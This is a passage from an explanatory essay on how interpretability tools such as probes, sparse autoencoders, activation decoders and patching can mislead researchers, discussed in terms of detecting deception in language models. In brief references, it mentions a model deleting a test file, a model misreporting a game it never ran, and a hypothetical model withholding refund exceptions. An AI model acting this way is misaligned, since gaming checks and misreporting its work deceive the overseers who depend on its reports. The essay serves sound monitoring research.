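2. Anything that can be worked out from the input can then be worked out from the activation.
3. A powerful enough probe with enough training examples can learn to work it out.

Conclusion: the success of such a probe does not show that the network worked it out first.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language network from 2018, using probes that labelled each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these assignments, so a probe can succeed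 at the control task only by identifying each word from its activation and memorising its label.

They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real and the random labels its selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

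The larger network scored 97.3%, about the same as the linear probe, but it could learn almost any list of labels nearly as well. On the task of finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, one such network scored slightly higher on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because words are easier to identify from its activations.

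Other researchers objected to the control tasks. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same random label every time, so *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained network, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Both objections are reasonable, and they suggest a narrower reading of selectivity, as a measure of how much a probe could have achieved by memorising words. A probe that identifies German verbs from their endings isn't memorising words, so it could still pass the selectivity test.

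Researchers today often use a simpler control that tests less, in which they randomly shuffle the labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to predict which of three states the evidence given to a model was in. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% with the real labels and fell to about 33%, the level of chance, with shuffled ones. But no probe, however powerful, can predict shuffled labels for new examples better than chance. The result therefore rules out some mistakes in the experiment, but it doesn't show that the probe was too weak to compute the answer itself.

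Neither kind of random label would expose the role-play problem. If a researcher shuffles the labels "deceptive" and "honest", the shuffled labels no longer coincide with role-play, so a probe that detects only role-play will do well on the original labels and badly on the shuffled ones, which makes it look highly selective. *Excess Separability* therefore requires a second control, the strongest classifier that researchers can build from the surface differences between the two groups of examples. If a program that only looks for phrases like "pretend you are" scores 94% and the probe scores 95%, the probe's result gives little reason to think it detects deception.

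### Black and white, or mine and yours

A probe can also mislead when the labels are correct and nothing else coincides with them, because the researcher has to choose a concept before training the probe. A good example is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only lists of moves such as "A4", not the board or the rules. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

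Linear probes did poorly. Their error rates never fell below 20% on the trained network, compared with a best of 26.7% on an untrained copy. Probes with a hidden layer did much better, with an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network but never below 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then examined the same network with different labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their best results were:

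| Labels | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | Not reported |

The choice of labels matters because the network predicts moves for both players. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 when a square holds a disc belonging to the player about to move, and −1 when it holds the opponent's. Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so a black disc gives +1 on odd turns and −1 on even turns, and a white disc gives the opposite. A linear probe multiplies this number by a fixed weight, so it gets the colour right on only half the turns, whatever the weight. Adding the turn as a second input doesn't help, because the probe can only take a weighted sum of the two. A probe with a hidden layer can use the turn to reverse the sign on even turns.

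The 75% figure is about what we would expect from a probe that recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of the rest. About 53% of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, and guessing half of the remaining 47% correctly would bring the total to 76.5%.

If researchers had used only linear probes and the labels "black" and "white", they might have concluded that the network hardly tracked the board. Using a more powerful probe, researchers concluded that it tracked the board in a complicated way. With the labels "mine" and "yours", they found a simple pattern in the same activations. None of the measurements was wrong, but the claim that the representation was not linear was true only of the concept Li and colleagues had chosen.

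There are reasons to think that "mine" and "yours" are closer than colour to what the network computes, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. The rules for a legal move depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that attend only to one player's moves, and they could change the network's predictions in the expected way by altering activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions. Probe accuracy alone could not have settled the question, because 98.7% and 99.6% are both excellent.

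"Deceptive" may be a concept that a probe reconstructs from others the language model uses, as "black" was in Othello-GPT. For example, the model might separate answers by whether they please the person asking, and the probe could combine that with a few other distinctions. Researchers found a concept that better fit Othello-GPT because they knew the rules of the game, but nobody has an equivalent list of rules for conversation.

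### Decodable but not used

Othello-GPT also shows that a network can carry information without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions, including a single-layer one whose predicted moves were legal about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read "mine" and "yours" from its activations about as well as from the first layer of the full-sized network, where accuracy was 90.8%. But altering the activations to correspond to a different board did not change the small network's predictions to match. In the full network, such changes worked mostly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probe was near its most accurate there.

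A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may hold the same information in more than one place. In the last layers, interventions probably fail because the network has already used the information to choose a move. In either case, a probe may score highest in a layer where the network doesn't rely on the information the probe reads.

Three studies from 2026 found similar gaps in other models. The most detailed, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was told to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". An existing truth probe scored a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

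To see what the probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations at layer 20 into features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in each would affect the model's answer. Of the top 100 features in each ranking, only 12 were the same. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed:

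| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Compared with the features high in both rankings, the features most aligned with the probe had about half the effect on the answer but about three times the effect on the probe's score. A developer who inspects a probe's most heavily weighted features to learn what a high score means could therefore be misled about the model.

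However, the paper's title suggests a bigger gap than the experiment found. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction from the activations, 18.1% of answers changed, so the probe had found something that the model used. They also used the probe to choose features, taking into account how active each one was, and removing 16 of these changed nearly as many answers (17.6%). In a check on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed only 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so these features did not simply control dishonesty. The main results cover only one model, one layer and one task.

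Speech models provide a clearer case of unused information. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) split activations into the part that a model's output stage reads directly and the rest. A speaker's emotion could be decoded from the rest, but replacing the rest with its counterpart from another recording had an effect of at most 0.0206, on a scale where 1 would mean that every answer changed. In one model, Qwen2-Audio, replacing the part that the output stage reads had an effect of up to about 0.50.

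*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that write out several candidate answers before settling on one. Swapping an internal state changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. A probe that seems to predict a model's decision may therefore be detecting the candidate the model is about to mention. The paper describes decodability as "a property of a reader". The researchers treat the result as exploratory and draw no causal conclusion because their planned intervention had failed a preliminary check.

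Information that a network doesn't use can still be valuable for detection, just as mud on a hiker's boots can show where she has been even though she found her way with a map. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about a simple probe that detected when a model with a hidden trigger was about to misbehave. But a probe that reads unused information is reliable only while that information stays correlated with the behavior. Further training could break the correlation and make the probe fail, even if the behavior stays the same.

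## Do the features and descriptions a tool produces belong to the model?

A probe can find only the concept it was trained to find, and the first researchers to probe Othello-GPT chose "black" and "white" when "mine" and "yours" fitted better. Other tools split activations into parts or describe them in sentences, and the names come later. This avoids choosing the wrong concept in advance. But the parts may come from the text given to the network or from the tool's own design, and the names may depend more on the labeller than on the network.

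### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

The best-known tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It handles each activation in four steps:

1. An encoder computes a score for every entry in the dictionary, much as a probe computes a score for one concept.
2. A sparsity rule keeps a few of these scores and sets the rest to zero. One common rule, TopK, keeps the k highest.
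3. A decoder multiplies each surviving entry's direction by its score and adds up the results.
4. The difference between this sum and the original activation is the reconstruction error.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3.2, 3.9), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). If the encoder scores each direction by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, the scores are 3.2, 3.9, 5.04 and −3.2. A rule that keeps only the highest-scoring entry will keep the third, and the decoder will return 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.02, 4.03). This is close to the original activation, so one entry describes it quite well.

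Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the error small across millions of activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common form of the quantity that training reduces:

loss = average of ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z)

Here h is the activation, z the list of scores, D the dictionary and b a constant. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, Ω, for using many entries or large scores, and λ sets its weight. TopK doesn't need the penalty because it limits the number of entries directly.

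This formula doesn't refer to concepts or to what the network does next with the activation. A hypothesis called superposition gives a reason to expect concepts anyway. A network may need to represent more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. It can do so by giving each concept its own direction, with slight overlaps, as long as only a few of the concepts occur at once. A tool that looks for a few directions at a time might then recover the concepts' directions.

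Whether an autoencoder recovers the true features depends on settings the researcher has to choose. In an experiment by Lamsiyah and colleagues on artificial data built from 128 known features, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 entries per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. With a language model, nobody knows in advance how many entries to keep.

A dictionary can also divide concepts among features in unexpected ways. A feature that seems to mean "animal" may stay inactive on the word "dog" because a narrower "dog" feature activates instead, which researchers call absorption. So an inactive feature is weak evidence that the information is absent. Absorption could also explain why no feature indicated a grader when Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file.

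### How a feature gets its name

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of directions without names. To name a direction, researchers run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages that score highest on that direction, and ask a language model what the passages have in common.

Describing a feature by what activates it can work well. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a feature in an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. A sentence and a photograph share no wording, so the feature probably responded to the bridge itself. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every response. Asked how to spend ten dollars, for example, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

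Most labels have less support. Suppose the passages that most activate a feature are scenes from novels in which a con artist talks to his victim. "Deception" fits these passages, but so does "dialogue in crime fiction". To choose between the labels, we need passages that only one of them fits, such as an honest conversation in a crime novel or a lie in a letter to the tax office. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a label in roughly this way, counting selected examples as weak evidence, correct predictions about unseen passages as moderate, and correct predictions about deliberately confusing passages as stronger.

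The passages with the highest scores are also unusual. The blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. The "guilt and shame" feature from the file-emptying case could be just as broad.

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, so researchers usually score the labels automatically. In one common test, a language model reads a feature's label and some passages with certain words marked, then judges whether the marked words activate the feature. A label scores well if it helps the model judge correctly. This reasonably tests whether the label describes the feature, but the label of a feature that responds only to the word "piano" will pass easily.

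### A dead fish and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to depend on the photographs.

The analysis had tested many small blocks of brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. If a scanner measures 10,000 blocks and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will falsely appear active in any fish. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each block when they test more blocks.

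The salmon was a null control, a case where the property being measured cannot be present. The equivalent for a language model is a network with the same layers but random weights. It has learned nothing, so it can't represent sarcasm or deceit. Researchers can make such a network in minutes, whereas neuroscientists can't obtain a living human brain that has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a small demonstration using 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomised version of BERT, an older language network. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance.

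Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, as it did for the salmon. A probe's success on a random network can be harder to dismiss, because the activations still contain information about the words in each review, and some words are more common in favourable reviews.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and several randomised versions of each. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many dictionary entries as the activation had dimensions, and used 32 of those entries at a time. They then picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder and had another language model label the features and score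 the labels.

In many of these settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, so no one could tell from the scores alone which network had been trained.

Heap and colleagues also ran the trained network on scrambled input. A word normally enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, but they gave it new random numbers whenever it occurred. The labels then scored close to chance.

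This suggests where many of the random networks' labels come from. The word "piano" enters a random network as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers turn it into a similar pattern each time. An autoencoder can give that pattern its own dictionary entry, and a labeller who calls the entry "the word 'piano'" will describe the activations correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about pianos. Heap and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open, but they found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few.

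### What a random network can't imitate

However, features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. Training therefore seems to produce features that group different words together. A wide range alone doesn't prove this, because features in the network with scrambled input also responded to many words, but their labels didn't predict when they would be active. A feature is more likely to reflect something learned if it responds to many different words and has a label that predicts when it will be active.

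The gap between trained and random networks was also larger in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones. A concept like a fork, where one piece attacks two others, depends on the position of the whole board, so a network has to compute it and can't read it from any single move in the text.

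It is useful to compare a feature labelled "deception" with the best feature from a copy of the same model with random weights. Suppose the trained model's feature scores the lie higher in 85% of pairs that each contain one lie and one honest statement. If the random copy's best feature reaches 80%, the wording of the lies explains most of the result. If it reaches only 52%, the trained model has learned something that helps to separate lies from honest statements.

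Researchers can also randomise part of a network, such as the later layers. If the feature survives, those layers did not produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several such controls, including copies of the network saved partway through training, because each tests a different explanation.

Passing this kind of test is necessary, but the same paper calls it a low bar. A trained model may well have learned what crime fiction sounds like, so a feature for crime fiction would beat the random copy even if it were mislabeled "deception". The control can show that training affected a feature, but not that the feature's label is correct.

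### Matched features that stay silent

Researchers who already know the direction of a concept can check a dictionary another way, by finding the entry closest to that direction by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers often ignore the sign and count the concept as found if the best match is at least 0.9.

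*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this practice on a toy network so small that every feature was known in advance. The network had to fit 32 features into 8 numbers, and it kept 22 and dropped 10. For 2 of those 22 features, the matching entry in a well-trained autoencoder was never active when the feature was present. With a poorly trained autoencoder, this happened for 17 of the 22.

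One cause is that a small network often saves space by giving two features opposite directions, for instance (1, 0) for rain and (−1, 0) for sunshine. A dictionary entry of (1, 0) matches both perfectly if we ignore the sign. But the entry's score is positive for rain and negative for sunshine, and the encoder sets negative scores to zero. Someone who uses this entry to monitor sunshine will never detect any, although subtracting the entry from an activation would still push the network towards sunshine. Better training does not remove the problem, because it comes from how the network arranged its features.

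Bal then looked for 83 concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He found matches for seven, one of which was silent. Seven matches are far too few to estimate how common the problem is, and the work comes from a single independent researcher. Perhaps more worrying, a handful of entries were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Someone who searched for only one of those concepts might have named the matching entry after it.

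More often, researchers don't know the direction and search for features whose activity correlates with some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such a search doesn't in general identify the features that produce the behaviour. The model Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the search method ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

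A model's features may vary together in ordinary text, so many different accounts of what each one does will fit the same data. Suppose a family always flips two hall switches together. A visitor who records the switches and the lamp for a year still can't tell which switch controls the lamp, and more records of the same kind won't help.

Researchers can inspect a neural network's connections and calculate the gradient, which shows how a very small change in each activation would affect the output. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict whether removing a feature would make the answer more or less likely. Among removals that had any effect, the predictions were right 91 to 97% of the time. Predictions from a linear probe were right only 17 to 35% of the time, perhaps partly because the probe read only the last token and so predicted no change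 for features active elsewhere.

### Why studies disagree about usefulness

Some studies find sparse autoencoders useful, and others find that simpler methods do better. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to what each study used for comparison. On Google's Gemma models, classifiers built from autoencoder features did well compared with classifiers that read only the activation at the last token. The advantage shrank when another study let ordinary probes combine information from all the tokens. The survey doesn't attribute the whole disagreement to this, because the studies also differed in other ways.

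One test compared two ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. Pushing the model's activations in a direction calculated directly from examples scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the corresponding method with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods were applied to different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap.

For a known target such as deception, a developer should compare a feature with an ordinary probe trained on the same examples, and the probe may well detect it better. A dictionary is more attractive when nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic's review of training transcripts for Mythos Preview used features partly this way, which let it flag odd episodes that nobody had written a test for.

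### Cats, cars and pointed shapes

In one famous case, a researcher helped to establish a label and later rejected it. The case involves a neuron (a single number in an activation) in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it to illustrate polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The neuron became a standard example in arguments for superposition, and so for using sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

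In his October 2026 essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, argued that a neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it responds to V-shaped flames too, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

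"Cats and cars" was a fair summary of the pictures that activated the neuron most, but people wrongly inferred from it that nothing connected those pictures. Once the neuron had a double name, they cited it as proof of arbitrary mixing and had little reason to look for a common shape. Cammarata had seen the pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing the neuron might detect.

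The new label is better because researchers can use it to predict how the neuron will respond to pictures that aren't on the list. Someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have expected it to respond to a pool table. A correct prediction is stronger evidence if the researcher made it before seeing the neuron's response, since it is easy to see a V in a picture once we know that the neuron responds to it.

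Even the new label needed correcting within weeks. The first version of the essay said the neuron was "not a cat and car neuron". According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October explained that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Some readers will probably keep repeating the first version.

Cammarata makes the wider claim that most neurons have one main meaning and that earlier researchers lacked the tools and patience to find it. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. From a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, too small to explain the difference. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is about 90%, counting the positive and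 negative directions of each neuron separately. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the work important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

The answer depends largely on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats these as offshoots of a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

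Nanda's objection seems right about the percentages. If any chain of associations counts as one meaning, a clever labeller can find one in almost any set of examples, and hardly any neuron could count against the theory. A null control would help here too. Someone could mix the top passages from two randomly chosen neurons, give the mixture to the same labellers, and see how often they find one main meaning. The 70% figure would be impressive if they found one in 3% of mixtures, but not if they found one in 50%.

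Some individual cases are harder to dismiss. One neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to seemingly random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". The connection could be checked, and a labeller could hardly have invented it.

Nanda also worries that a good description of one neuron may leave out what that neuron does in combination with others. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. So even a correct label for every neuron might not reveal what the network is doing.

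The case of one neuron also doesn't settle whether networks use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition, for example if the network's concepts lie along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Losing the cat and car example therefore removes a well-known argument for superposition but doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis.

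### Tools that put activations into words

When a feature's label is doubtful, we can at least check it against the passages that activate the feature. The newest tools describe a single activation in a sentence, with no list of passages to check the description against.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's input, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word, and ask something like "What instruction has this model received?" They train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answer. It works rather like a probe that accepts any question, so a developer can ask about a concept that was not in the training examples, but then nobody has checked the oracle's accuracy on that concept.

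The natural language autoencoder that Anthropic used on its Claude models is trained without known answers. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of a few scores. Training favours descriptions that let a second copy of the model rebuild the activation accurately, so a low reconstruction error is some evidence that the description carries real information. But an activation depends heavily on the text the model has read, so a summary of that text will help the second copy, and training will favour it, even if the model makes no use of what the summary mentions.

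### From the activation, the text or the decoder?

The decoder isn't given the original text, but it can often work out much of it from the activation and then comment on it as any reader might. The obvious control is to give the text alone to a second language model of similar ability and ask it the same question. If the decoder correctly identified 82 of 100 conversations in which a model had a hidden instruction, and the second model identified 80, the activations would have added very little beyond the text.

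This matters for the findings in Anthropic's system cards. Anyone who read the browser-game session could have written that the model never ran the game. A reader with only the text might also label Anthropic's staged audits as tests more often than they would real coding work. The decoder may still be right, but its sentences alone are weak evidence that the model represents what they describe.

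Researchers can get stronger evidence by keeping the text the same and changing the model. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a customer-service model to talk people out of refunds, leaves another copy alone, and gives both the same question. Before either copy starts to answer, the text is identical, so someone who sees only the text could only guess which copy is which. If they can tell the copies apart from the decoder's output, the difference must have come from the activations.

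A decoder can also fill gaps with information from its own training. To test for this, researchers need a subject on which the decoder and the model under study differ. They could train the model to state that a ferry leaves from pier 4 and the decoder to state that it leaves from pier 7. If the decoder then describes one of the model's activations as about pier 7, that detail came from the decoder. In a natural language autoencoder, both trained parts start as copies of the model under study, so they normally contain the same information as the model. This makes the descriptions more often right about ordinary facts, but researchers can't tell whether a fact came from the activation or the decoder unless they create a difference on purpose.

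Null controls also apply to decoders. Researchers can feed a decoder activations from unrelated conversations, or from a randomised network, and count how often it still mentions a given topic. In the deleted test file case, the decoder produced sentences about a grader on about a tenth of the tokens. If it also does so on 8% of tokens in ordinary coding sessions, the repetition means very little. If the usual rate is one in 1,000, something in that session's activations probably caused the repetition.

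With a natural language autoencoder, researchers can also test a single phrase. They can change "knows that it never ran the code" to "believes that it ran the code" and have the second copy rebuild the activation from each version. If both versions give equally close results, the claim about knowledge contributed nothing measurable to the reconstruction, and the decoder may have added it only because it fit the story. If the original gives a much closer result, the phrase carries information, but it may not have its ordinary meaning, because two copies trained together could come to use "knows" to stand for something else. So researchers should also try a paraphrase such as "is aware that it did not execute anything". If the words have their ordinary meaning, the paraphrase should work about as well.

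In the refund case, suppose a decoder describes an activation as "leaving out an exception in the fare rules". This is weak evidence that the model was withholding something, because fare rules usually have exceptions and a language model given only the topic could have produced the same description. If the description instead mentions a waiver for passengers who are moved to an earlier flight, the developer can look for that waiver in the pages the model had opened. If it is there, and neither the customer nor the reply had mentioned it, the description would be much harder to explain as a guess.

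## Does changing a representation show what it means?

A decoder can correctly describe information in an activation that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes. A change in the output is better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, which shows only that the information is present. But it doesn't show what the thing they changed should be called.

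### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers usually change an activation along one direction. Suppose the activation for a refund question is (2, 1) and the direction a developer has labelled "deception" is (0.6, 0.8). The activation contains 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units of that direction.

To remove the direction, the developer subtracts that amount of it, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), and runs the rest of the network from there. Suppose she does this for 200 refund questions where an exception applies. The model normally omits the exception from 60 answers, but with the direction removed it omits it from only 15. The direction was necessary for most of the omissions, at least on these questions. She should also try removing a random direction, since almost any damage might change some answers. If removing the original direction doesn't reduce the omissions, it could still matter, because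 other parts of the network may have compensated for its removal.

Steering means adding the direction. Adding 3 units of it to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4). Anthropic did something similar when it amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If the steered model leaves out exceptions it would normally mention, then adding the direction is enough to cause omissions. The model's ordinary omissions may still have other causes.

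Patching means replacing part of a model's activation on one input with the corresponding part from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store an activation from that prompt, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of its own. They can also patch only the amount of the activation that lies along a single direction. Suppose a second refund question has the activation (3, 4), which contains 5 units of the "deception" direction. Patching that amount into the first question raises it from 2 units to 5 and again gives (3.8, 3.4). The arithmetic is the same as in steering, but the amount added is set by a real input.

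If the model now puts the Colosseum in Paris, the swapped part carries a difference between the two prompts that affects the answer. That difference could be the Eiffel Tower, France, or just the word "Paris". Researchers could make the same swap in "The language spoken near the Colosseum is". The answer "French" would suggest the part carries something about the place, while "Paris" would suggest it carries only the earlier answer.

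These conclusions hold only for the inputs that researchers tested. If every dishonest prompt in an experiment also asks for role-play, swapping representations between dishonest and honest prompts may transfer the role-play rather than the dishonesty.

### Matching an algorithm step by step

Researchers often want to know how a model reaches an answer, not just which direction affects it. Causal abstraction is a way to test a proposed algorithm against a network. An example from Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, concerns two-digit addition. To add 27 and 64, a child adds 7 and 4, carries the one, and adds it to 2 and 6. To test whether a language model does the same, researchers would:

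1. Write down the algorithm with its intermediate steps, such as "is there a one to carry?"
2. Map each step to part of the network's activations.
3. Run the algorithm on 27 + 64, but give the carry step the value it has in 18 + 11, where nothing is carried. The answer changes from 91 to 81.
4. Run the network on 27 + 64, but swap in the matching part of its activation from 18 + 11, and see whether it also answers 81.

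They repeat this for many pairs of sums and measure how often the network and the algorithm agree, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. If the two agree for every step and every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This test is stricter than checking whether the network gets sums right. A network that had memorised every sum would correctly answer 91 before the swap, but we would have no reason to expect it to answer 81 afterwards.

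The map needs its own evidence because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each step takes place. Researchers often find the map with distributed alignment search, which adjusts one direction or a few until swaps along them produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The search optimizes for passing this test, so it may find directions that pass but have little to do with how the network normally works.

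### A pathway the model does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen with a tiny network that copies its input. Given a number x, it computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

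Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and patch in a direction from a run on 5. If they patch the third number, the hidden numbers become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as expected. If they instead patch along the diagonal between the first two numbers, the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 5, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch uses variation in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second number, which is normally 0.

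Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John giving someone some milk, the model fills in "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. To do so, it keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this in two places. One was inside a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that it removed the preference entirely:

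| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects later steps | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects later steps | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When the researchers left out the part of the direction that can't affect later steps, most of the effect inside the layer disappeared, but most of the effect in the residual stream remained. They called the result inside the layer an "interpretability illusion" and expect such illusions to be common. The layer computes 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later steps, which leaves a lot of unused variation for a search to pick up.

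Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the same check to the tiny network's third number, which everyone agreed produced the output. Keeping only the part of that direction that affects the output gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction failed the check too. They also considered the GPT-2 result too weak to count as a discovery, because only 4.2% of answers flipped. They noted that the preference measure can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

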